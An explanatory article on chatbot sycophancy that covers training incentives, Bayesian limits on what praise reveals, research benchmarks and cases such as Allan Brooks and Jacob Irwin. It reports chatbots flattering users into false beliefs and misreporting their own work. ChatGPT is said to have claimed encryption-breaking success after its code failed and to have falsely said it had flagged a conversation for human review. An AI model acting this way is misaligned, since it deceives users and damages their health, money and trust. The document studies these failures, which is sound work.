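# Chatbot praise for flawed business and scientific ideas: whether it leads to costly failures, and how to test an idea

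## What does a chatbot's praise tell you about an idea?

People now use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to judge ideas, such as a business plan before they quit a job or a physics theory before they write to a university. Suppose a man plans to rent plants to small offices for £90 a month, including delivery and watering. He asks a chatbot for its opinion of the plan, and it replies that the plan is excellent, with a clear market and smart pricing. Whether this should make him more confident in his plan depends on how often the same chatbot gives the same praise to plans that fail, which the reply doesn't include.

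A chatbot validates an idea when it tells the user that the idea is good, correct or likely to succeed. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, so a chatbot that praises a sound plan validates it without being sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) similarly counts agreement as sycophancy only when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

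Researchers have not settled on one definition of sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five ways of measuring it in the work they reviewed, none of which checked whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic. Many definitions require a factual error. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) also counts groundless praise, which suits business plans better, since "smart pricing" is hard to prove false. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophantic Praise* that praise and agreement can occur separately. A chatbot might correct the man's fuel costs and call the plan brilliant in the same reply.

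An idea is flawed if someone could have shown at the time that it was wrong or very unlikely to work. If £90 a month does not cover the van, the driver and the dead plants, the plan is flawed, and someone could have found that out in an afternoon with a spreadsheet. But the plan was reasonable and unlucky if the sums worked and half the clients then gave up their offices in a pandemic, so a bankruptcy alone does not show that the praise was wrong.

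### How training on ratings can reward agreement

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict how a passage continues. To make the model a useful assistant, developers train it further on ratings of its responses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them using several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and an update makes the higher-rated kinds of response more likely. Some of those signals come from people who compared two answers and chose one, or who pressed a thumbs-up button. If these people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the training rewards agreement and the model agrees more often, even if no engineer intended it.

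In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered people so noticeably that the company began withdrawing it within days. The update made several changes at once, including a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Users who tried the model before launch had liked it. But when asked in the abstract what they want, people in an international survey cited by *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) named truthfulness more often than any other value.

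How far do raters lean towards agreement? Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic had collected for training. A match with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer the rater chose, though raters rewarded truthfulness too. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, then worked out what such a lean does during training (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). When training pushes gently, the change in how often a model endorses a user's mistake is roughly

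change in agreement ≈ β × Cov(agreement, reward)

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards reward. The covariance is positive when agreeing answers earn more on average than correcting ones. To see how often that is so, they took questions on which the user had suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them all with public reward models, which are programs that stand in for human raters. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions the agreeing responses scored higher. On the others the same training pushes the model towards correcting the user, so ratings do not simply breed agreement with everything.

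The newest check suggests that human raters are less responsible for chatbots' agreement with users than they had seemed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a team at Meta, examined three collections of human choices between answers. People picked the more validating answer more often than the less validating one, by 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. The margin was often widest where the user was right. The team also found other sources of agreement. One was the grading instructions for automated judges, where a rubric for "supportiveness" could reward replies that validate the user's views. Stricter human raters would not remove agreement from that source.

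### From praise to a loss

For a chatbot's praise to cost the man with the plants his savings, all of the following must hold:

1. The idea is flawed.
2. The model endorses it.
3. The user's confidence rises.
4. The user commits money or time.
5. The world rejects the idea: customers do not buy, the measurement disagrees, the proof has a gap.
6. The user would not have committed without the endorsement.

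Each link needs its own evidence, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for the next. A saved conversation can show that the model endorsed the plan. Showing that the endorsement made the man more confident requires measuring his confidence before and after, because he may already have been certain when he started the conversation. Bank records can show what he spent and when.

In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who wants to put all of his retirement savings into a single cryptocurrency. They argue that a bare "great idea" from the chatbot might do little, while a reply that credits his expertise in finance would make him more confident in the plan, but they offer no experiment to support this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did test a related claim, that models agree more when they have information about the user. When they gave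 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average.

The last link depends on what the same person would have done, and lost, without the chatbot's validation. Nobody can observe this in a single case. People put their savings into bad plans long before chatbots existed, and some who do so now would have gone ahead with a relative's encouragement instead. Allan Brooks came to believe during long chatbot conversations that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, but even his well-known case doesn't establish what he would have done without the chatbot. Finding out requires comparing groups of similar people, some with the chatbot's advice and some without.

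### Base rate and likelihood ratio

Two numbers determine how much a piece of feedback should move anyone. The base rate is the share of comparable ideas that succeed, before anything is known about this one. The likelihood ratio is how much more often the feedback goes to good ideas than to bad ones; a ratio of 1 means that the feedback carries no information. Bayes' rule combines them:

odds after the feedback = odds before × likelihood ratio

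In an example with invented rates, 100 of 1,000 business plans are good, and a chatbot praises 95% of the good plans and 85% of the bad ones. It therefore praises 95 good plans and 765 bad ones, so a praised plan has about an 11% chance of being good (95 out of 860), up from the base rate of 10%. Criticism is rarer and more informative. The chatbot criticises 5 good plans and 135 bad ones, so a criticised plan has about a 4% chance of being good.

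A trial, such as asking office managers for a deposit, could replace the chatbot. If good plans pass it 80% of the time and bad ones 10% of the time, 80 good plans and 90 bad ones will pass, and the chance that a passing plan is good rises to about 47%.

| Feedback (all rates invented) | Good ideas that get it | Bad ideas that get it | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the idea is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
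| Chatbot praises | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 11% |
| Chatbot criticises | 5% | 15% | 0.33 | 4% |
| Passes the test | 80% | 10% | 8 | 47% |
| Fails the test | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | 2% |

This chatbot praises nearly every good plan, but its praise tells you little because it also praises 85% of bad ones. The test recognises fewer good plans but is far more informative, because it rejects most bad ones. Even so, a plan that passes the test is still slightly more likely to be bad than good, since bad plans outnumbered good ones nine to one at the start. Asking the chatbot again doesn't help much either. Ten independent endorsements, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.12, would raise the chance that a plan is good to about 25%, but ten answers from one model to the same text are far from independent.

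Measuring the real ratios requires a set of ideas whose outcomes are known. Without one, experiments can still show how closely feedback follows quality. Sharma and colleagues asked five AI assistants for comments on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions, then repeated the request with a remark such as "I wrote the poem" or "I really like the argument". The comments on the same text became more positive after such remarks, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. The part of the feedback that follows the user's attitude goes to good and bad ideas alike, which pulls the ratio towards 1. This affects criticism too, because a user who mentions doubts about a plan will get some of those doubts back. *Pander Score* (2026) similarly defines a model as sycophantic when its support for a factual claim follows the user's apparent stance beyond any new evidence the user has supplied.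 The assistants that Sharma's team tested date from 2023, so the size of the effect may have changed.

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested newer models. They estimated how much praise each contribution warranted, given its quality and what one would expect of that user, and compared this with the praise in the reply. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, warranted praise rose about 200-fold on their scale, from 0.04 in the least deserving tenth of the exchanges to 8.12 in the most deserving tenth, while actual praise rose a little over fourfold, from 0.43 to 1.87. The warmth of the praise therefore carries some information, but a user who sees one reply has nothing to compare it with. The test material was arithmetic, exam questions, moral reasoning and deliberately meaningless sentences that sound profound, and the estimates of warranted praise rest partly on the researchers' own sense of what is excessive.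 The result shows that praise varies much less than merit does, but it does not give a likelihood ratio for business plans.

A user who takes such praise at face value gives it too much weight as evidence. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who reason perfectly by Bayes' rule about a yes-or-no question, starting at 50%. In each round, the user states an opinion and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence. Believing the chatbot is impartial, she multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 1.5. But a fully sycophantic chatbot picks or invents evidence for whatever opinion she has just stated, so the correct multiplier is 1, which would leave her odds unchanged. Twelve more replies for one side than for the other are enough to take her from 50% to 99%. Half the users of the fully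 sycophantic chatbot became at least 99% sure of the false answer within 100 rounds. Restricting the chatbot to true statements lowered that share, as did warning users about sycophancy, but neither eliminated the problem. Because the users are simulated, the results show only that agreement can produce false confidence in someone whose only error is trusting the chatbot, and to some extent even in someone who is suspicious of it.

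### What a model, an expert and a test can observe

A chatbot bases its feedback on what the user typed, patterns from its training text, and any web pages it looks up. It also uses what the conversation reveals about the user, and the experiment with profiles suggests that this can make the feedback worse. The chatbot that praised the plant business had the owner's account of the market but could not ask the office managers who would have to sign. If the owner forgot the cost of the van, the reply may well have left it out too.

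In expert review, people with a record in the field judge an idea before anyone tries it. They read much the same document as the chatbot, but they also remember how similar ideas turned out. Someone who has run a plant-rental firm, for example, will ask about the van. An expert's verdict is still a prediction, and experts can be polite to friends or dismissive of outsiders, so their likelihood ratio needs measuring just as the chatbot's does.

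An empirical test is a trial whose result depends on customers, measurements or data, not on anyone's opinion of the idea. One example is asking ten office managers to pay for the first month of a service and counting how many do. But a test directly measures only the conditions it was run in, so ten payments in one town in spring are weak evidence of how many clients will renew after a year.

How a verdict is reached matters more than whether a chatbot or a person delivers it. If a chatbot runs the owner's figures through a program, or passes a proof to a proof checker (software that accepts only valid steps), the result doesn't depend on the chatbot's opinion, as long as the program or the formal statement captures the idea correctly. If the ten managers are old friends who pay out of kindness, their payments are no better evidence than opinions.

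## What happened to people who acted on a chatbot's praise?

### Allan Brooks and the numbers that change over time

Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT for both its opinion of his theory and proof, and it told him that the theory worked. Brooks was a 47-year-old corporate recruiter in Cobourg, Ontario, who had never finished high school. On 6 May 2025, he watched a video about the number pi with his eight-year-old son and then asked ChatGPT to explain it. He remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. Over the next few days, this grew into a theory, which ChatGPT called "chronoarithmics", that numbers change over time, gaining new properties.

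Milton (2026) reports in *Man vs. Machine* that after only 36 messages, ChatGPT was telling Brooks he had put into words what leading thinkers in physics and philosophy were only beginning to suspect. He asked whether he sounded delusional, and it answered "not even remotely crazy". He objected that he had dropped out of school, and it cited Leonardo da Vinci as a precedent. Two days in, it said he had something worth patenting, which technology companies and universities might license.

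The most detailed account of the conversation is DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times article from August 2025. The reporters had Brooks's complete chat history, in which he wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him every time. Because he kept asking the same model in the same conversation, he got hardly any new information by repeating the question.

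Brooks also wanted to see the theory work. ChatGPT suggested trying it on the knapsack problem (how to fit the most valuable set of items into a limited load). He could have checked whether it worked there by using small examples with known answers. ChatGPT showed him how to set up a website for running code and wrote the programs. Brooks had no training in computing and, as Milton writes, no idea what the code was doing. ChatGPT then told him that the theory could break the encryption that protects banks and governments. The Times reporters found that it had first written real programs for this, but when they made little progress, it claimed success anyway.

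The newspaper asked Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, whether the theory had any merit. The formulas and programs didn't persuade him. He said that the text mixed exact technical terms with looser meanings of the same words, and that language models often "just cheat" when asked for code to verify something. Brooks couldn't tell whether the programs tested his idea.

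He spent little money. His ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month according to DT Next and $275 a year according to Milton. But he spent a lot of time, eventually over ten hours a day, and used up a week of holiday while his work suffered. On 15 May he began sending warnings to the authorities, including the US National Security Agency and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. He also sent LinkedIn messages to cryptography experts across North America. ChatGPT drafted the messages and advised him to call himself an independent researcher on his profile.

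Almost nobody answered Brooks's messages. The Times reporters mention one reply, from a mathematician at a US federal agency who asked for proof. Milton also mentions one, from a cryptography expert who sent Brooks some puzzles to solve and then stopped replying. The silence did not refute the theory, because an expert who ignores an unsolicited message has not judged its contents. But ChatGPT presented the silence as support, telling Brooks that people weren't responding because his findings were so serious, and that a security agency was probably watching him.

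Brooks had already asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, a leading question, and it had flattered him too. On 24 May he described the theory to it again as a hypothetical, and it put the chance that he was right close to zero. For half an hour he carried messages between the two chatbots, until ChatGPT agreed that the discoveries were false. A second chatbot's opinion had ended his belief in the theory, after more than two weeks in which no independent person had tested it.

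Accounts differ on how long this lasted. The Times reporters give 300 hours over 21 days. Milton mentions both three weeks and a 19-day exchange, and the latter fits the dates from 6 to 24 May. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) says "nearly a month". Spending 300 hours over 21 days would average more than 14 hours a day, so the total may include time when Brooks was waiting or doing something else.

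Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, obtained the transcript from Brooks and ran OpenAI's safety tools on one conversation of more than 200 messages. Milton reports that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks unwaveringly in 86% of its messages and told him that he was special in 91%. Software produced these figures from a single conversation in the middle of a crisis, and they don't show how often ChatGPT treats other users this way. But they establish more firmly than any evidence in the other cases that the model endorsed the idea, which is the second link in the chain from praise to loss.

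Adler also reported that after Brooks realized the theory was false, ChatGPT told him it had flagged the conversation for urgent human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot do this. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about the psychological harm, and its first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. Adler told Fortune (2025) that users tend to assume people are watching for the worst cases, but here "the human safety nets really seem not to have worked as intended".

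Brooks kept his job through the episode, then left it at the end of 2025 for paid work at the Human Line, a support and advocacy group for people with similar experiences. In November 2025 he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for financial, reputational and emotional harm. OpenAI had not filed a defence when Milton's article came out in March 2026, but it told him that the experience was "incredibly heartbreaking" and that it was improving how ChatGPT responds to distress.

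ChatGPT encouraged Brooks's theory most persistently, but some of his friends were enthusiastic too. His best friend of 20 years looked at a screenshot and replied, "You might be onto something!" His brother, however, told him to snap out of it.

### Jacob Irwin's faster-than-light paper

Jacob Irwin is also suing OpenAI, and these details come from his side of the lawsuit. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* describes him as a 30-year-old cybersecurity professional from Wisconsin who is on the autism spectrum and had no psychiatric history. He had used ChatGPT for coding and everyday planning since 2023, and in April 2025 he started discussing quantum physics with it. By 18 May he was telling his mother that he had discovered how to travel faster than light, a project he called ChronoDrive.

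The complaint quotes ChatGPT calling ChronoDrive one of the most robust faster-than-light systems ever proposed. ChatGPT also told Irwin that his paper held up "shockingly well" after the two of them had attacked it from every angle, and it listed energy curves, feedback loops and relativistic paradoxes among the problems he had solved. Such praise is more persuasive than plain flattery because it sounds like a test result. But ChatGPT had done the attacking itself, in the same conversation in which it was praising him. When Irwin said he could not believe he had made such a discovery, ChatGPT replied that he had done it in his trailer, without a billion-dollar laboratory or a team of PhDs.

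Irwin sent 1,460 messages in two days and released a white paper on 24 May, his thirtieth birthday. The complaint doesn't mention any physicist reading the paper or anyone taking measurements during those weeks. He stopped because he had a breakdown. His mother took him to an emergency room two days after he released the paper, and in June a psychiatrist diagnosed "Brief Psychotic Disorder, likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions". According to the complaint, he spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals between May and August, lost his home and will probably have to retrain for a new career.

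The complaint gives dates for four hospital stays, which add up to 53 nights or 57 days, so either its stated total is wrong or a stay is missing from the list. It attributes the loss of the home to "massive financial instability" but gives no amounts. The quoted messages are the strongest part of the complaint because OpenAI can compare them with its own records, although Irwin's lawyers chose which ones to quote.

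Irwin and Brooks also share a lawyer, Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project, and their complaints use some of the same phrases. Both men allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic", and both call what happened a tragedy that was "not a glitch". The people who wrote the complaints are therefore partly responsible for the resemblance between the two stories, although Brooks's transcript independently supports his.

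In both cases, ChatGPT later produced apparent confessions. When Irwin's mother asked it to assess what had gone wrong, it listed failures such as escalating the story instead of pausing it, and the lawyers attached the list as an exhibit. Brooks got a long apology and several documents, including a "gaslighting log". These confessions are poor evidence, because a model that agrees with a user's theory is also likely to agree with the accusation that it misled him. ChatGPT's apologies to Brooks also included the false claim that it had reported itself.

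### Joe Alary's operating system

Joe Alary, a producer for a Toronto morning show, wanted to build an operating system that would care for its owner as an assistant, therapist and friend. He named his chatbot AImee, and Milton writes that it soon convinced him he was also on the way to a grand unified theory of physics. When his employer checked on him, he replied that his work "could change the world".

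Over five months Alary lost 60 pounds in weight and spent more than $25,000 on computing equipment. His therapist thought he sounded manic and called the police, and he spent time in a psychiatric ward. He was prescribed mood stabilisers but refused to take them after AImee agreed with his doubts about the drugs. Still believing in the project, he hired programmers in the United States to build an interface for it. They found nothing they could use in his files. Alary had been saving each day's work over the previous day's, and the work was pseudo-code, text that resembles a program but does not run.

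Any programmer could have found this in the first week and saved Alary most of the money. He went to one only when he needed something built, because nothing in his conversations with AImee had suggested that the work might need checking.

Alary's story rests on interviews, and reports differ on how much he spent. Futurism's *Man Wakes Up Homeless, Realizes He Fell Into AI Psychosis*, which draws on his interview with the magazine Slate, puts his spending at nearly $12,000. That may be an earlier total or leave out some purchases. Futurism also mentions an investor who threatened to kill him if he did not deliver, so other people may have lost money on the idea too.

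Two more accounts provide less evidence. Tom Millar, a former correctional officer in Ontario with post-traumatic stress disorder, proposed a new theory of the Big Bang, and his chatbot hailed him as a visionary physicist. Milton reports that by the time Millar gave up the theory, he had been in a psychiatric ward and his wife had left him. Adam Thomas told Slate that he lost his job as a funeral director and all his savings over four months of talking to chatbots. But he does not seem to have been pursuing a business plan or a theory, so his losses are weak evidence about the effects of praising ideas.

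Brooks, Irwin, Alary and Millar all fell for their theories in the spring of 2025. OpenAI had just given ChatGPT a better memory of users' earlier chats, and in late April it released and withdrew the flattering update to GPT-4o. That update cannot fully explain these cases, since Brooks asked his question about pi about a week after OpenAI had promised to fix the problem. Other chatbots also behaved this way. The reporters whose work DT Next reprinted gave excerpts from Brooks's conversation to two rival models of the time, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked each for the next reply. Both affirmed his supposed breakthroughs much as ChatGPT had. All of these models are more than a year old, and OpenAI designed GPT-5, released in August 2025, to flatter users less. The cases show what could happen with the chatbots of 2025, and today's may behave better or worse.

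### Krafton's plan to avoid a bonus

Sane, well-advised people also act on what chatbots tell them, and one such case went to court. Krafton, the publisher of the video game PUBG, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in October 2021. The deal included an earnout of up to $250 million, an extra payment the sellers would receive if the business did well enough after the sale. By 2025 the studio was preparing to release Subnautica 2, the sequel to its best-known game. Krafton projected that a successful launch that August could trigger a payment of $191.8 million, or $242.2 million in the best case, according to the gaming site Icy Veins, which quotes the court's opinion. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, feared that paying it would make him look like a "pushover", and he tried to find a way to avoid it.

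Kim asked ChatGPT whether Krafton could cancel the earnout. According to Icy Veins, ChatGPT answered that this would be difficult. Kim carried on regardless, and ChatGPT helped him plan the attempt. The National Law Review describes a strategy document for use if the two sides failed to reach a deal, written with ChatGPT's help. It recommended getting Krafton's version of events to the public first, locking down the publishing rights and the studio's access to its development systems, and preparing legal defences. ChatGPT does not appear to have flattered anyone here.

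On 1 July 2025 Krafton dismissed the studio's leaders and said it did so because they intended to release Subnautica 2 too early. It replaced the chief executive, Ted Gill, with a part-time one who had never played a Subnautica game, according to *How a Buyer’s AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026).

The former owners' representative sued in Delaware, and in March 2026 Vice Chancellor Lori Will ruled that Krafton had no valid cause for the dismissals. She wrote that Kim had "consulted an artificial intelligence chatbot to contrive a corporate 'takeover' strategy" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). She also found that "Krafton followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations", according to eDiscovery Today's *ChatGPT’s Recommendations Key in Defendant’s Strategy to Take Over Plaintiff Company* (2026). The court put Gill back in his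 job and gave the studio more time to earn the bonus, so Krafton still faces the payment it had tried to avoid. The court left damages for a later phase.

The ruling is good evidence that ChatGPT's advice shaped what Krafton did, because a judge found this after a trial in which both sides could contest it. The record is incomplete, however, since Kim admitted deleting some of the relevant chats. The ruling is weak evidence about praise, because Kim wanted to escape the earnout before he opened ChatGPT, and its first answer was discouraging. A chatbot that objects to a bad plan once and then helps with it may do as much damage as one that calls the plan brilliant, but researchers measuring flattery would miss that behavior.

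### Tests, illness and sources

| Case | Was the idea tested? | Was illness involved? | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks | Not independently; Tao reviewed it afterwards | Disputed | Full transcript |
| Irwin | No test described | Yes, a diagnosed psychotic disorder | Court filing by one side |
| Alary | Yes, when programmers opened the files | Yes, he spent time in a psychiatric ward | Interviews |
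| Krafton | Yes, in court | None reported | Court ruling, as quoted in the press |

Illness makes it harder to tell whether a chatbot's praise caused the harm. Someone in a manic episode may spend recklessly, sleep little and believe he has made a great discovery, whether or not anyone praises him. He may also talk to a chatbot all night because he is manic, in which case the long conversations would be partly a symptom. The specialists who looked at Brooks's case did not agree on whether he was ill. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford, read hundreds of pages of his chats and saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, and she thought his cannabis use mattered. The therapist Brooks began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional, according to the article that DT Next reprinted. Vasan had only the transcript, and the therapist met Brooks after the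 events were over.

A medical case report gives clearer evidence about the order of events. Østergaard (2026), in *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness who used ChatGPT intensely while writing his master's thesis. Over eight weeks he came to believe that he had found a way to predict the stock market and that it would protect Europe from the tariffs the United States imposed in April 2025. ChatGPT kept confirming this, and he contacted several politicians about it. He was admitted to a psychiatric ward, recovered, and had a full-time job seven months after discharge. Østergaard concludes that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The man's history makes it less likely that an earlier illness explains the episode, but many people have a first manic episode in their twenties, so he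 might have had one without ChatGPT.

The sources also differ in which links in the chain they can support. Brooks's transcript records the praise, his growing confidence and his doubts day by day. People tend to forget such doubts when they tell the story later. A complaint contains only what helps the plaintiff. Interviews are best on what people felt and worst on figures, as Alary's two totals show. A court ruling is the most reliable source on what people did, though Krafton's contains little about how confident ChatGPT made Kim. For the last link, that the person would not have gone ahead without the chatbot, the only evidence in any of these sources is the opinion of someone involved or of an expert looking back.

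People in the scientific cases mostly lost health, time, work and family life. Brooks spent little more than the price of a subscription on his theory, and its failure did not depend on customers. Alary came closest to an ordinary business failure. He had a product, equipment, hired programmers and an investor, but he was ill for much of the time and never had a customer. None of them was like the man with the plants, who is healthy, hears that his plan is excellent, spends his savings on it and then finds that offices will not pay.

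## How often do chatbots praise ideas that do not deserve it?

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o more flattering on Friday 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. Late on Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback, which made the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". Willison (2025), a software developer, called the post "relatively thin".

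In a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI said it believed that the new signal from users' votes, together with the other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its automated tests before the launch had looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but no pre-launch test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the launch because the users who tried the model liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision and promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process.

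Neither post mentions business plans or estimates how often the model praised bad ideas. The closest statement is OpenAI's admission that the update could urge "impulsive actions". The episode does show that a developer can release a badly sycophantic model without noticing.

Some weeks later, a Reddit user told ChatGPT that he wanted to find people whose jars would fit other people's spare lids. NDTV's *ChatGPT Talks Man Out Of Quitting Job For 'Awful' Business Idea* describes his screenshots of the conversation. ChatGPT called the idea "kind of brilliant in a poetic way", but when he said he was going to quit his job for it, ChatGPT told him not to, "at least, not yet". When he claimed to have resigned already, it suggested ways to undo the resignation. He was probably joking, since he called the plan awful when he posted the screenshots. A study that counted only compliments would have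 missed the warning in this conversation, but one set of screenshots can't show how often ChatGPT gives such warnings.

### Praise for personal conduct

Measuring a rate takes many prompts and something to compare the replies with. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in the journal Science, tested 11 models on three sets of prompts:

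- 3,027 requests for personal advice, which Reddit users or professional columnists had also answered;
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, all of them cases where the community had decided that they had;
- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document.

The researchers counted how often a reply explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On the advice requests, the models' endorsement rate was on average 48 percentage points higher than the human answers' rate. The models sided with the user in 51% of the Reddit disputes, although the community had not sided with the user in any of them. They also endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

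The most widely quoted result is that the models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. This figure is easy to misread because it is a gap in percentage points. On the advice requests, humans endorsed the user in 39% of the answers that took a clear side, and the models did so in about 87%, more than twice as often. The 49 appears to be an average of the gaps across the sets of prompts. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) applies it only to the advice requests and the Reddit disputes, while the original article also includes cases of deception and illegality.

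The 87% figure covers only replies that took a clear side. The researchers left out replies that were neutral or only implicitly supportive, because human annotators could not reliably tell the two apart. This removed between 57% and 86% of each model's replies to the advice requests, according to the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). When all replies are counted, GPT-5 explicitly endorsed the user in 39% of its replies and people did so in 12% of theirs, while two of the smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, did so about as often as people. Most of the models still endorsed users more often than people did, but in far fewer than 87% of their replies.

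The models also differed widely in how often they endorsed the harmful acts. Among replies that took a clear side, the share endorsing the act was 22% for Qwen2.5-7B, 29% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 57% for GPT-5 and 71% for DeepSeek-V3. The team ran these tests between March and August 2025 and used a version of GPT-4o from before the April update. The human answers to the advice requests came from columnists and from top-voted comments by strangers, who may be blunter than the friends and relatives people usually ask.

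Cheng and colleagues studied personal conduct, not business or scientific ideas. They excluded advice questions that had an objective answer, and whether offices will pay £90 a month for plants is a question of that kind. The material closest to business was a set of 193 statements about financial irresponsibility, including one from a tenant who had been avoiding his landlord for weeks. A model that excuses a user's behavior in a quarrel might also praise his business plan, but this study did not test that.

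The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them wrong, and read a reply that either sided with them or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

People who got the agreeing replies rated themselves as more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the live conversations. The 25% increase is about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. Yet they rated the agreeing replies as better and were more likely to want to use the model again. In one experiment the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that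 an AI had. People trusted the AI less, but its replies influenced them just as much.

These experiments compared agreeing replies with disagreeing ones. Every group got advice, so the results can't show how much of the difference came from agreement making people surer and how much from disagreement making them less sure. The team had considered a neutral reply, but found that people often read neutral replies as support.

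### Proofs of false theorems

Mathematics allows a stricter test because whether a theorem is true is not a matter of opinion. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) took problems from high-school competitions held in 2025 and had a model turn each one into a false but plausible statement. For example, one problem asks for all functions with a certain property, and the altered version asks for a proof that a non-zero function has it, although none does. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist checked and refined the statements, leaving 504.

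The researchers asked ten models to prove these statements and counted a reply as sycophantic if the model missed the flaw and invented a proof. GPT-5 did this least often, in 29.0% of cases, and DeepSeek-V3.1 most often, in 70.2%. Another model labeled the replies, and its labels matched the researchers' in 95% of a sample of 250.

A model that invents a proof may have missed the error rather than deferred to the user. To see how much a problem's difficulty mattered, Petrov and colleagues split the problems that require a full proof by whether the model could prove the original, true version.

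| Model | False proofs, all 504 statements | Proof problems whose true version it could prove | Proof problems whose true version it could not prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.0% | 21.5% | 47.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33.7% | 42.4% | 43.2% |
| Grok-4-Fast | 40.0% | 34.6% | 46.8% |
| Grok-4 | 43.4% | 41.0% | 45.6% |

The first column also includes 183 problems with a definite final answer, on which the models tended to do better. GPT-5 invented proofs more than twice as often when it could not solve the original problem, so much of its failure seems to come from a lack of ability. Difficulty made almost no difference for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

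These rates limit how much a model's proof should persuade someone who cannot check it. Even if GPT-5 offered a proof of every true statement, its likelihood ratio on statements like these would be only 1 ÷ 0.29, or about 3.4. The limit for DeepSeek-V3.1 is 1.4. Today's stronger models probably do better than those of 2025, because the models that solved more of the original problems usually invented fewer false proofs. DeepSeek-V3.1 was an exception, with the third-best score on the original problems and the worst record on the false ones.

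### Reviews of scientific papers

Peer review is closer to what Jacob Irwin wanted for his faster-than-light paper, and it lets researchers compare models with human experts reading the same kind of work. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) had models review papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Although the prompt did not ask whether the conference should accept the paper, 47 of 50 reviews (94%) by Llama, Meta's open model, contained phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution". So did 21 of 50 reviews by Qwen (42%), 16 of 50 by GPT (32%) and 44 of 192 by humans (23%). With so few reviews, the gap between GPT and the human reviewers could be due to chance. Some of the papers will also have deserved the praise.

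*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) found that peer reviews written with AI help were more lenient towards weak papers. The study examined more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine-learning conferences, using vocabulary to estimate which texts a model had helped to write. At ICLR, reviewers who had used a model scored papers higher on average, by 0.25 points for papers written without noticeable AI help and 0.63 points for papers written with it. When the researchers took paper quality into account, they found that the gap was larger for AI-assisted papers because those papers were more often weak, not because the models favored AI-written prose.

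They also had models write entire reviews on their own. The ratings were too similar to separate good papers from bad ones. Such a score has a likelihood ratio close to 1, even though the model isn't replying to a hopeful author. Asking a chatbot for a formal review instead of an opinion may therefore not be enough to make its verdict informative. Human reviewers who used a model were much less lenient than the model alone.

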